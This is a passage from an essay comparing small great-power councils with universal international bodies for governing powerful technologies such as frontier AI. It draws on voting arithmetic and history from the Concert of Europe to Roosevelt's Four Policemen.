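# Small Standing Councils versus Universal Membership in International Bodies for Powerful Technologies

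## Two ways to seat an international body

States that want common rules for a dangerous technology usually set up an international body to make and oversee them. Its founders must choose which states will take the decisions, and there are two basic models. A restricted council is a decision-making organ that seats only some of the affected states, usually the most powerful. A universal body is open to any state and gives each member one vote or an equal say. Some organisations combine the two, as the United Nations does with its Security Council and General Assembly. The Assembly is a plenary, an organ in which all members sit. In a combined organisation, the argument is over how much the council may decide without the plenary.

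Suppose that two states can build a certain machine, that ten others can supply parts for it, and that an accident with it would harm all 193 members of the UN. The two builders could agree on limits by themselves, but the other 191 governments would then live with a level of risk that the two chose for them. The builders could also bring in the ten suppliers and form a supplier club, a group of states that export a sensitive technology and agree on common conditions of sale, so that no third state gets the parts. Or all 193 could vote, which would give an overwhelming majority to the 181 states that neither build nor supply anything. Those states could order the builders to stop work while giving up nothing themselves, and the builders might refuse.

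### Seats, votes and deadlock

People arguing about councils and assemblies tend to treat three questions as one: who sits in the body, what vote a decision needs, and what happens if the members reach no decision. A treaty can combine the answers in almost any way.

Choosing the members of a small council is difficult because which countries matter most depends on the measure. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, reviewed proposals for "minilateral" climate bodies, meaning small groups of key states, and found suggested memberships ranging from about twenty down to two. The writer Moisés Naím had asked for a "magic number", the smallest group of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. Only China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India rank in the top ten for all three of greenhouse-gas emissions, economic output and population.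 Members can also be chosen on grounds other than power. The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) distinguishes a club of established democracies from a concert of major powers and from ad hoc coalitions for single problems. A few great powers that claim the right to decide for the others form a directorate. A standing council is permanent and meets regularly, unlike a conference that governments call for one crisis.

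The strictest voting rule is unanimity, which gives every member a veto, the power to block a decision that the others support. Consensus is a little looser, since a decision passes if no member objects and a doubtful government can stay silent. A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half. The Charter of the United Nations, for instance, requires two thirds of the members present and voting for General Assembly decisions on important questions. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for example by financial share or use, and a double majority requires majorities in two separate groups of members, such as builders and non-builders. Under either rule, every state can have a seat while powerful states keep more than an equal say. The voting rule for AI is unsettled, and *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering forty-nine proposals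 for new bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among its open questions.

The same voting rule can produce a strict regime or an ineffective one, depending on the default rule, which determines what happens if the body fails to decide. This default gets less attention than it deserves. If the treaty bans the machine until the members license it, a deadlock stops both builders. If the treaty permits the machine until the members forbid it, a deadlock lets both continue, and a builder with a veto can cause that deadlock alone.

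### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9. A body of *n* members that requires unanimity then adopts it with probability 0.9 to the power *n*. In a body of 193 members, a two-thirds majority needs 129 votes. The expected number of supporters is about 174, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the proposal is almost certain to pass. The table adds two lower levels of support for comparison.

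| Members and voting rule | Each accepts with probability 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unanimity | 81% | 49% | 36% |
| 5, unanimity | 59% | 17% | 8% |
| 15, unanimity | 21% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 193, unanimity | about 1 in 680 million | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 193, two thirds | practically 100% | about 85% | about 3% |

When support is broad, the largest body is the most likely to reach a decision if it votes by two thirds and the least likely if it requires unanimity. The voting rule also matters for a council of fifteen, which succeeds 21% of the time if all members must agree. If nine votes suffice and only five members hold a veto, as in the Security Council, it succeeds 59% of the time, practically the same as five members alone. However, the right-hand column shows that once support falls below the two-thirds threshold, the plenary almost always fails, and the two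 builders by themselves would do better.

Real governments do not decide independently. Negotiators put several matters into one package, so a state will accept a clause it dislikes to get one it wants. States also pay each other. *Side payments*, a modelling study of climate clubs, found that one or two large emitters could start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of world emissions, if the global benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. Strong states can also threaten to withdraw aid, trade or protection. These practices make votes move together. If the 193 states voted as five blocs, unanimity would succeed 59% of the time, and if they voted as a single bloc, 90% of the time.

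Other pressures make agreement harder. A member that knows its vote is indispensable has a reason to hold out for better terms. Two rivals who each fear the other's advantage may also be much less than 90% likely to accept the same text, so a council of two can deadlock more often than a larger council whose members have few conflicts with each other.

After these corrections, the percentages are of little use as forecasts, but the example still shows that the voting rule can matter more than the number of seats. It also shows that majority voting can produce decisions the plenary may be unable to carry out. Under the first set of assumptions, at least one of the two builders rejects the proposal in 19% of cases, and the plenary adopts it anyway.

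### The case for a council

Supporters of councils worry about those cases. A limit on the machine is useless unless both builders keep to it, so the body needs almost no one's consent but theirs. According to Falkner, most minilateral proposals assume that unequal power is inescapable and that a lasting agreement has to reflect it. On this view, weak states are worse off with a treaty that strong states refuse to join than with one that strong states wrote.

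The second argument is speed. Under the UN Charter, members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace "in order to ensure prompt and effective action". The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise expects narrow coalitions to handle some AI problems because they can move faster than bodies with a wider membership. However, small size may not be the whole cause. *International AI Institutions* attributes the speed of clubs such as the G7 and G20 to their members already agreeing to some extent, but two rival builders do not have that advantage.

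Secrecy is another argument for a small council. Falkner writes that negotiators behind closed doors find it easier to build trust and are less tempted to posture for an audience at home. Falkner's example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, which began with 23 countries and completed five rounds of tariff talks in its first twenty years, largely out of public view. A dangerous machine's weaknesses, and the methods inspectors use to detect it, may also be things nobody should discuss before 193 delegations.

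Supporters of small councils often cite the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. Two weeks of talks among all the parties produced no treaty, but at the end a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Falkner accepts that the small group made this agreement possible but adds that it succeeded by leaving out the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Negotiating in a smaller group does not change the members' interests, and the large emitters mainly had costs to divide, unlike the early GATT members, who all stood to gain from their bargains.

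There is also a moral argument for councils. The Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) reports the argument that, on a subject as important as climate change, an undemocratic deal is better than no deal. That holds if the alternative really is no deal, which is often disputed.

### The case for equal voice

The opposing case rests on sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same standing, whatever their power. *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020) traces the idea to the Enlightenment and above all to the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who wrote in 1758 that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as much a sovereign state as the mightiest kingdom. Practical lawyers had doubts early on. Georg Friedrich von Martens, writing in the 1790s, thought that powers would never adopt such equality, even among their representatives. The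 UN Charter nevertheless lists sovereign equality first among its principles, in Article 2(1).

The UN Charter affirms sovereign equality but gives five named states permanent seats and a veto, so equal legal standing evidently does not entail an equal vote. While the UN was drafting a declaration on friendly relations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1970, many Western governments took sovereign equality to mean only legal equality. Formerly colonised states wanted it to cover economic inequality as well, but failed to get a clause on the free disposal of their natural wealth. Sovereign equality therefore establishes that no state is legally subordinate to another, but the case for one state, one vote requires a further argument.

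Consent is an argument for universal membership, because people who must live with a risk should have a say in how much of it there is. In a speech in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). At a summit in Bridgetown that November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados complained that small states often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she also wanted the power to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them.

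Advocates of equal voice also expect wider compliance, since a government that helped write a rule has less reason to resist it. Two cases Falkner describes give this some support. The United States, China and India challenged the European Union's plan to bring all international airlines into its emissions trading scheme. No state ever challenged the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and Falkner thinks this is largely because every major economy had accepted the treaty. But the objectors to the airline scheme were powerful states, so the case is stronger evidence about the effects of leaving out such states than about leaving out small ones like Barbados.

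The last argument is that the two builders could write self-serving rules that keep newcomers out and leave their own machines alone. In 1945 the Netherlands objected to the draft of the UN Charter on these grounds, warning against special rights "virtually placing the great powers above the law". The smaller states signed in the end. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, they reluctantly accepted the resulting hierarchy in exchange for a security system with a broad membership.

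### Few producers, worldwide effects

In many fields, the choice between a council and a universal body is less stark because a small group can attract new members by offering them benefits. The GATT grew from 23 founders into a trade organization of 161 members by April 2015, partly because members enjoyed lower tariffs and better market access than outsiders. Protection from a dangerous machine cannot be reserved for members, because whether its builders keep to safe limits affects everyone's safety.

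This strengthens both the case for a small council and the case for universal membership. Signatures from the two builders are enough to remove most of the present danger, and 191 more add little at first. But the other 191 states cannot escape the consequences by staying outside, and they have few ways to influence the builders. The balance may also shift with time. Once the technique spreads or a supplier breaks ranks, a state outside the council can become the third builder, and the council would then need its cooperation.

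Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, closely resembles the invented machine. At Bridgetown, Guterres said that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponize AI. In Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that developers may build the models in a few places, but the risks can spread anywhere. He cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

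Both methods were used in the same month. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Bridgetown meeting, a few days later, expected some 150 participants. Its organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses off the agenda, although Guterres repeated his support there for a ban on autonomous weapons.

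### Five questions for comparing the cases

Bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and AI differ too much for a single measure of success, but the same five questions apply to all of them:

1. Did the body decide quickly?
2. Did the powerful take part?
3. Did outsiders comply?
4. Could the body adapt when power shifted?
5. Did states accept it as legitimate?

Speed means the time taken to reach a decision with some content. Without that condition, the Copenhagen Accord would score too well, because it was reached quickly but contained little. Participation means whether the states that could wreck the arrangement signed, stayed, paid and accepted limits on themselves, since signing alone is easy. Outsiders are the states without a seat or an effective vote in the forum that made the decision. In a universal body with a strong council, most members can be outsiders.

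Lim (2025) similarly argues that global governance should give great powers reasons to join and enforce the system, adjust to changes in the distribution of power, and still constrain those powers. These aims conflict. A permanent seat gives a great power a good reason to join, but it is hard to take back, and Article 23 of the UN Charter still lists the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as a permanent member.

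Legitimacy is the hardest of the five to assess. Falkner separates input legitimacy, which comes from fair and inclusive procedure, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Keeping people safe may earn a council acceptance, and an assembly may lose acceptance if it only talks while the danger grows. The useful evidence is whether states obeyed, protested, left or set up a rival body when a decision went against them.

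## The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1914

For much of the century after Napoleon's defeat, a few states settled Europe's largest disputes among themselves, in an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. The victors, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia, let France join them in 1818. Supporters of great-power councils still refer to the Concert, and Franklin Roosevelt used it as a guide when he planned the UN Security Council, according to *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017).

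### Meetings without votes

The victors established their special position in stages. In a secret article of the peace with France in May 1814, they reserved the future balance of power in Europe for the allies to settle "amongst themselves". In June 1815 the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna combined the separate territorial bargains in one treaty, so that any change to a border concerned every signatory. In Article VI of the Quadruple Alliance, signed on 20 November 1815, the four powers agreed "to renew their Meetings at fixed periods", in person or through ministers, to consult on their common interests and consider how best to preserve the peace.

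The founders wrote down very little else. Article VI sets no interval between meetings and no voting rule, and the Concert never had a secretariat. The practice of meeting at fixed periods lapsed after 1822. From then on, governments called a meeting when a crisis seemed to need one, and usually left the work to their ambassadors in the host capital. Lascurettes counts 26 meetings between 1814 and 1913. The Concert was therefore only partly a standing council, because it had permanent members but no regular meetings.

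The Concert's main rule, which Lascurettes traces through several of the treaties, was that no power would change a border in Europe without the consent of the others, or at least without consulting them. The five governments reached that consent without voting, and Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, stresses that none of them had a veto. A power that disliked a decision but had no overwhelming interest at stake could stand aside while the others went ahead, and a majority could put pressure on a member that broke the rules. At Vienna, for instance, the other powers forced Prussia to give way over Saxony. Lascurettes thinks a formal Prussian veto would have wrecked the congress. But the others could overrule a great power only as far as they were ready to fight it, so in practice a determined member with a large army could block many decisions.

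The allies gave defeated France a seat only three years after Waterloo. In 1815 they had stationed an army there for up to five years, with a review after three. At Aix-la-Chapelle (now Aachen) in October 1818, they agreed to withdraw it by 30 November and fixed France's remaining payments at 265 million francs. On 4 November they invited the French minister, the duke of Richelieu, to join their present and future deliberations, as the documents in Hansard's *Convention between his Britannic Majesty and his Most Christian Majesty* show. It helped that France again had a king of whom the allies approved.

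At the same congress the five made a promise to other states, which faced its hardest test in Belgium. They would meet on matters that specially concerned other states only if those states formally invited them, and those states would have the right to take part.

### The Belgian settlement, 1830 to 1839

In 1815 the powers put the Belgian provinces under the Dutch king, William I, to form a barrier against France. Brussels rose against William in August 1830, and in October the Belgians declared independence. The danger for the rest of Europe was that France would intervene for the Belgians and Russia for the Dutch. William asked the powers for help, and their envoys began meeting in London on 4 November. Lord Palmerston, who became foreign secretary that month, spoke for Britain, and the veteran diplomat Talleyrand spoke for France.

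The envoys called for a ceasefire at once and accepted in December that the kingdom would have to split. On 20 January 1831, eleven weeks after they began, they set the terms. The Dutch would keep the territory of their old republic. The Belgians would get most of the rest, but not Luxembourg, and their country would be permanently neutral.

The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Protocole N° 10* lists only the envoys of the five powers as present at the meeting on 18 January. They resolved that day to send instructions to their commissioners in Brussels. A member of the Belgian congress, de Robaulx, protested that the nation would rise en masse to defend its rights. The Dutch accepted the January terms in February, but the Belgians refused them.

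The powers had more success in restraining one another. The Belgian congress had offered the throne to a son of the French king, Louis Philippe, which would have tied the new state closely to France, but Louis Philippe declined. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Protocole N° 21*, the French envoy told the conference on 17 April that France accepted the January terms, including Belgian neutrality, and would recognise a Belgian king only if he accepted them too.

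In June the powers offered the Belgians better terms, and Leopold of Saxe-Coburg took the throne. This time William refused. Hansard reports that in July Palmerston declined a request in the House of Commons for all the Belgian protocols because the Dutch and the Belgians might still go to war. Within days William's army invaded. It routed the Belgians but withdrew when a French army marched in, and the French later went home under British pressure.

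In October 1831 the five drew up 24 articles that were less favourable to Belgium and gave William parts of Luxembourg and Limburg. The Belgians signed in November. William still refused, so a year later Britain and France blockaded the Dutch coast, and French troops took the citadel of Antwerp from its Dutch garrison. Austria, Prussia and Russia had approved the terms but left the fighting to the other two.

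William did not give in until 1838. By then the Belgians had held the disputed districts for years and objected to handing them over. The powers reduced Belgium's share of the old kingdom's debt but insisted on the borders. William's acceptance, printed in the Dutch official gazette, the Staatsblad, in 1839, was based on the articles the five powers' envoys had set in October 1831.

The five great powers agreed among themselves fairly quickly but needed eight years to make two small states accept their terms. Those states complied because of a blockade, a siege and the lack of a great power willing to fight for them. But the settlement lasted, and no great power fought another over Belgium until Germany invaded it in August 1914.

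Some of this success may have been luck. Fuehr, a German partisan writing during the First World War, called the role of Austria, Russia and Prussia scarcely more than a formality, because a revolt in Poland was occupying them. He had a motive for belittling the treaty, which Germany had just broken, but the Russian army that might have helped William did spend most of 1831 fighting the Poles.

### Decisions about the absent

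The powers held no conference for the Poles, who rebelled three months after the Belgians. Their ruler, the tsar, was a member of the Concert, and his army crushed them. It was much easier for the powers to give away a minor king's territory than a member's. Müller concludes that they ignored and suppressed a people whose wishes clashed with a member's interests.

In 1815 the great powers showed that they favoured monarchies over republics by letting the kingdom of Saxony survive but not the old republics of Genoa and Venice. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, the powers avoided a clash over Africa by dividing it, at the expense of the people who lived there.

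In return, small states in Europe gained some protection. According to the historian Paul Schroeder, whom Lascurettes quotes, they had never been so confident that no great power would conquer them as they were between 1815 and 1848. Müller gives the example of Switzerland, which won Neuchâtel from Prussia with the help of French and British mediation, in exchange for some symbolic concessions to the Prussian king. This protection covered a state's borders, but the Concert split over whether it also covered a people's right to change their own government.

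### Troppau, Laibach and Verona

Revolutionaries forced a constitution on the king of Spain early in 1820. Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary and a founder of the Concert, set out his government's position in a cabinet paper of 5 May, *Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*. He wrote that the allies had united to free Europe from French conquest, and "never" as "an Union for the Government of the World". Britain would act when a real danger threatened Europe, but it could not act on speculative precautions, because its system of government depended on popular support.

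In July the revolution spread to Naples, threatening Austria, which dominated Italy. The Austrian minister Metternich met the Russian and Prussian leaders at Troppau that autumn, while Britain and France sent only observers. On 19 November Austria, Russia and Prussia presented a protocol that they had drawn up without telling the other two. Under its terms, any state that changed its government by revolution would drop out of the European alliance if the change threatened other states, and the allies could bring it back by force.

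Castlereagh answered on 16 December in a despatch that the Austrian Academy of Sciences has published with the congress records. He argued that the treaties bound the allies only to deliberate together if France had another revolution, and gave them no power over anyone else. He then asked whether the five would accept the rule for themselves. If they did, foreign troops could enter Britain on the judgement of other governments, although British law barred the king from bringing them in without Parliament's consent. States outside the scheme might form alliances against it, and peoples who feared invasion might arm themselves and turn republican. He warned that the scheme would lead to a general government of Europe under "a superintending Directory", which would destroy independent action, above all in the smaller states.

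Castlereagh's argument is one of the best that a member of a directorate has made against one, but it did not help the Neapolitans. He objected to a general right of intervention but accepted that a state in immediate danger could intervene on its own account, so Britain would not oppose Austria in Naples provided that Austria took no territory. At Laibach (now Ljubljana) in 1821, the eastern powers agreed to abolish the Neapolitan constitution, and an Austrian army did so.

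At the Congress of Verona in 1822, the powers discussed Spain. One British objection to the allies' draft was that it seemed to promise the Spanish royal family protection that Spain's own laws did not give them, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Kongress von Verona I. Affaires d'Espagne Sitzung vom 20. November 1822* (2018). Britain again stood aside, and in 1823 a French army restored the king's absolute power.

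Lascurettes argues that the Concert survived this quarrel because it was loosely organized, and that a formal veto would have left it hopelessly deadlocked by 1820. The powers could disagree about revolutions and still cooperate on Greece and Belgium. In his circular of January 1821 (Hansard, *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*), Castlereagh insisted that the dispute would not disturb the alliance on any other subject. Liberals in Naples and Madrid would have welcomed a deadlock if it had kept foreign armies out, but it probably would not have, because the Concert's default rule let a power act alone if it failed to get joint approval.

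### The breakdowns of 1853 and 1914

Lascurettes dates the real decline to the revolutions of 1848, which drove the last of the founders from office. Their successors had less experience of the Concert and had to answer to publics that disliked concessions to foreign rivals.

In July 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube to support its claim to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire. Ambassadors in Vienna drafted a compromise, the Vienna Note, and Russia accepted it. The Ottoman government, which had not helped write the note, demanded changes and declared war in October after Russia refused them. Britain and France joined the Ottoman side in March 1854. The council's method had failed when it needed the consent of an outsider that, unlike William in 1832, could expect two great powers to back it.

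Müller reads the Crimean War as a case of enforcement, in which two members stopped a third from expanding. Lascurettes sees it as a symptom of decline, which the peace made worse. The victors barred Russia's fleet from the Black Sea, which broke the unwritten rule against humiliating a great power. Russia escaped the restriction in 1871. By then, the Concert had prevented none of the wars that united Italy and Germany.

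The ambassadors' conferences continued, and some succeeded. One in London in 1912 and 1913 helped end the First Balkan War. On 26 July 1914, with Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed another. France and Italy accepted, but Germany refused, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. No rule required Germany to attend or Austria-Hungary to get permission before going to war.

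Müller suggests that governments and peoples had grown complacent because every previous crisis had ended in a diplomatic settlement. The powers had also never found a way to limit their arms race. Russia, which was falling behind in technology, had proposed limits, but other powers, notably Britain, resisted.

### Did the Concert keep the peace?

Apart from the Crimean War, no war between 1815 and 1914 involved all or most of the great powers. Lascurettes also cites data showing that no European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859. Scholars disagree about how much of this the Concert explains.

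Schroeder argues that nineteenth-century statesmen could repeatedly find agreed solutions to critical disputes, and that nothing similar happened in the eighteenth century. The political scientist Robert Jervis explains how a forum could have had this effect, by making negotiation easier and giving each government better information about the others. He also quotes the terms on which the powers agreed to recognise Greek independence, in which they gave up in advance any claim to territory, exclusive influence or special commercial advantage. Jennifer Mitzen relies on the founders' intentions. They did not believe that the new map would keep the peace by itself, so they renewed their alliance and added an article on consultation. This is good evidence of what they intended, but it does not show whether the consultations worked.

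Sceptics point to how the great powers behaved and how power was distributed among them. Korina Kagan calls the Concert a myth. She studied the powers' behaviour from 1821 to 1841 in the Eastern Question, their rivalry over the declining Ottoman Empire. Joint rules should have been most visible there, because the temptation to grab territory was strong, but Kagan finds self-interest instead. Branislav Slantchev accepts that the peace lasted but credits the territorial settlement. The powers' spheres of influence roughly matched their military strength, and the two strongest, Britain and Russia, were also the most satisfied. If so, the settlement enforced itself, since the states best able to overturn it had the least reason to try.

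Both sides can cite many of the same events as evidence. In 1841 Louis Philippe gave up French ambitions in Egypt, explaining that all the great powers had a duty to preserve the European equilibrium. Lascurettes counts this as restraint. A sceptic would reply that the other four powers had sided against France the year before, so Louis Philippe had to retreat and would naturally have given a principled reason for it.

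Müller, who believes the Concert functioned until the eve of the First World War, reports that its members met most often between 1849 and 1869. Those years include the Crimean War and most of the wars of Italian and German unification, so frequent consultation was not enough to keep the peace. Müller argues that the members met because they saw the danger, and that they kept the wars from spreading across the continent. This is plausible, but containing wars is a smaller achievement than preventing them. Slantchev's explanation fits the change better, because the settlement of 1856 left Russia deeply dissatisfied. The meetings probably mattered most in cases like Belgium, where the great powers already wanted to avoid a war and needed terms that all five could accept.

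### A concert of six

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a global version of the Concert in March 2021, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for about 70% of the world's economic output and military spending. Unlike the original, it would have a permanent headquarters with senior representatives from each member. The six would seek consensus without votes or formal procedures, and leave binding decisions to the UN and other existing bodies.

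Haass and Kupchan acknowledge that the six might fail to agree, and that success would often mean managing a threat without removing it. Western governments would also have to accept authoritarian ones as legitimate partners, which Haass and Kupchan think is necessary for cooperation across ideological lines. They admit that such a small membership would reinforce hierarchy among states. As a partial remedy, they would give the African Union, the Arab League and two other regional organisations permanent delegations, which would join the talks when their regions were discussed. The five powers made a similar promise in 1818, but the Belgian case showed that such a promise guarantees little.

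Others would admit more states. A study group to which Lascurettes belonged ranked countries on eight measures, including population, military spending and contributions to peacekeeping. Its shortest list has ten members, adding Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia to the six. Müller imagines 15 to 20 and thinks the G20 comes closest to what is needed. A body of that size would act less efficiently, but Müller accepts this because events anywhere now affect every region. Müller also wants the concert to explain itself in open debates at the UN General Assembly, because the old Concert's secrecy bred distrust among the states outside it. Lascurettes worries more about opinion at home, and advises leaders either to persuade their publics to accept compromise or to shield the talks from them.

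A harder problem is that members could still act alone when they believed their vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan hope that constant dialogue would make this rarer, and suggest that a concert founded after the Cold War might have prevented Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine. Eleven months after they published the proposal, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nobody can say whether a concert would have stopped the invasion, but without votes or binding decisions it could only have tried persuasion, as Grey did in 1914.

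Their general defence is that a workable arrangement is better than an ideal one that nobody can build, and that the likely alternative is a world that no one manages. In 2019, Müller had doubted that a concert was workable. The founders of 1815 had learned restraint from two decades of war, but Müller saw little restraint in Trump, Putin, Xi or Modi. Changing such leaders' minds might take a catastrophe on the scale of the Napoleonic Wars, the kind of disaster a new concert would be meant to prevent.

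## Plans for great-power rule, 1907 to 1958

The members of the Concert had little need to argue about membership, because in 1818 five states clearly outranked the rest of Europe. By 1900 there were eight great powers by the usual count, two of them outside Europe, and several other countries thought they deserved to be the ninth. Governments that wanted to formalize great-power leadership now had to name the members, and the states left out could see the list before they signed. Governments made five such attempts between 1907 and 1958, often with the Concert in mind.

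### The Hague court of 1907

Forty-four states sent delegates to the second peace conference at The Hague in 1907. The first conference, in 1899, had created a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which despite its name is mainly a list of arbitrators from which governments in a dispute can choose. The Americans wanted a real court with salaried judges who would sit permanently and build up case law. Germany and Britain supported them. A bench with one judge from each state would have been too large, so the sponsors proposed seventeen judges. Each of the eight great powers would have a judge for the court's full twelve-year term, and the other 36 states would take turns in the remaining nine places, for periods that depended on their rank.

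Ruy Barbosa, the head of the Brazilian delegation, led the opposition. According to the legal scholar Obregón, he argued that the plan would institutionalize the world's hierarchy, violate the equality of states, and lead to deadlock and an arms race. If military strength earned a country a judge, countries that wanted one would have a reason to arm. In a 1907 speech, reprinted in English in Loureiro's *Rui Barbosa*, he said that sovereignty gave states of very different size and wealth an element of "moral commensurability". Under his own plan, every state would name a judge, and groups of judges would take turns sitting.

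Equality was a better argument against this plan than it would be against a security council, because a judge needs only to know the law, while a council that orders a blockade needs members with navies. The sponsors' best reply was that great powers would not take important disputes to a court on which they had no judge.

The American delegate Joseph Choate also suggested electing the judges, but too few delegations agreed. The conference approved a draft treaty for the court that left out how to choose the judges. It recommended that governments bring the treaty into force once they had settled that point, but they never did.

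The same conference did accept eight permanent judges for another court, which was to hear appeals over ships captured in war. Brazil refused to sign, and about ten states signed with reservations about the bench. The British House of Lords finally stopped the court in 1911 by rejecting the necessary legislation, so the small states' resistance was not the only obstacle to a ranked court.

Governments solved the problem of how to choose judges in 1920, when they drew up the statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice. The Council and the Assembly of the new League of Nations would vote separately, and a candidate needed a majority in both. The great powers could use the Council to block a set of judges they disliked, and the other countries could use the Assembly to do the same, but the statute guaranteed no country a seat. Barbosa was among the first judges, according to *Ruy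 Barbosa*, an obituary by Scott, who had argued for the American plan at The Hague.

### The League Council and the crisis of 1926

Article 4 of the League of Nations Covenant reserved permanent Council seats for five great powers, the main victors of the First World War, and had the Assembly elect four more members. The United States never joined, so the Council began with four permanent and four non-permanent members. Most decisions needed unanimity, which gave non-permanent members such as Greece the same power to block them as France. A League member without a Council seat could sit as a full member whenever the Council discussed a matter that specially affected that country, a firmer version of the promise the Concert of Europe had made in 1818.

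The Assembly raised the number of elected seats to six in 1922. In 1926 Germany's application caused a crisis over permanent seats. Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which would take effect only when it joined the League, and it would join only with a permanent Council seat. Poland, Spain and Brazil then asked for permanent seats too, and Germany refused to enter if any other state got one at the same time. Time reported that Spain and Brazil had told their delegates to veto Germany's seat unless their own countries received one. Brazil vetoed it that March, and the special Assembly session called to admit Germany ended without admitting it.

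*Brazil and the league council crisis of 1926* (2007) finds that Brazil had been following its own agenda at Geneva for years, although many contemporaries assumed that another government was manipulating it. Brazil argued that without the United States, the Americas had no permanent member on the Council. But other Latin American delegations asked Brazil to give way, so its claim to speak for the continent was weak. Brazil had also reversed its position since 1907, when it opposed permanent places for anyone.

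A committee found a compromise that summer. According to the Evening Star's *League of Nations* (1926), the Council would have nine elected members, with three retiring each year, and the Assembly could re-elect a retiring member by a two-thirds majority. This created a third rank between permanent and temporary members, and Poland took one of these seats. Spain left the Council in June, but The Spectator (1926) noted that it also ratified an amendment to the Covenant, which removed an obstacle to the compromise. Spain later gave notice that it would leave the League, but stayed. Brazil gave two years' notice in June 1926 and left for good. Germany took its seat in September.

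| Date | Permanent members | Elected members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1922 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| September 1926 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Late 1936 | 4 | 11 | 15 |

If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, eight members agree unanimously 43% of the time and fourteen only 23% of the time. But the members added to the League's Council did not cause the League's worst failures. In October 1931, after Japanese troops had begun to occupy Manchuria, the Council voted 13 to 1 to ask Japan to withdraw them by a fixed date. Japan cast the only vote against, and it had been a permanent member from the start, so a council of the original eight would have failed in the same way.

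### Mussolini's pact of four

In March 1933 Benito Mussolini proposed to bypass the crowded Council. Under his plan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy would agree on a common policy and, where necessary, get other European states to adopt it. In his draft he also endorsed revising the peace treaties within the League's framework and giving Germany equal rights in armaments in stages.

Revision meant moving borders, and most of the borders Germany and Hungary wanted to move belonged to countries outside the four. The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *Retreat From Versailles* (1933) relayed a report from the Manchester Guardian's Italian correspondent, who expected the four to press Poland to compensate Germany, and Czechoslovakia and Romania to compensate Hungary. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, which had formed the Little Entente alliance against Hungarian claims, all protested. Polish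 diplomats campaigned against the pact on the principle of "nothing about us without us".

These four states had an ally in the proposed directorate, France, which used the negotiations to weaken Mussolini's draft until little of it was left. In the final version, signed in July, the four powers promised to consult one another and reaffirmed the League Covenant. UK Parliament's *Agreement of Understanding and Co-Operation (four Power Pact)* (1933) records that Britain ratified the pact that September, but lists no other ratification and no entry into force. Germany announced in October that it was leaving the League.

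Other states left out of the pact protected themselves in different ways. Turkey joined the Soviet Union and its neighbours in a group of treaties that defined aggression. A Turkish study, *Mussolini’nin “Dört Güç Paktı” Projesi ve Türkiye’nin Siyasal Eylemciliği* (2020), describes these treaties, which covered the region from the Baltic to the Persian Gulf, as the most important obstacle to the pact. They were probably less important than that, since the French had weakened the pact's text before the treaties were signed. Poland agreed a declaration of non-aggression with Germany in January 1934, so one effect of the plan was to loosen France's alliances.

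The objectors were right about the danger. At Munich in September 1938, the leaders of the same four countries awarded Germany the borderlands of Czechoslovakia with no Czechoslovak representative in the talks. The four leaders decided quickly, but Hitler broke the settlement within six months by occupying Prague.

### Roosevelt's Four Policemen

Franklin Roosevelt thought the League had tried to satisfy too many countries, the opposite of the lesson small states drew from its record. When the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, visited Washington in May 1942, Roosevelt told him that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China should police the world after the war. Molotov asked whether the Chinese had been told about the plan. The four powers would keep their arms and inspect everyone else. The countries to be disarmed included Germany, Italy and Japan but also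 France, Czechoslovakia and Romania, and the Soviet record of the talks adds Poland. Other states might join the four later, once they had shown they could be trusted.

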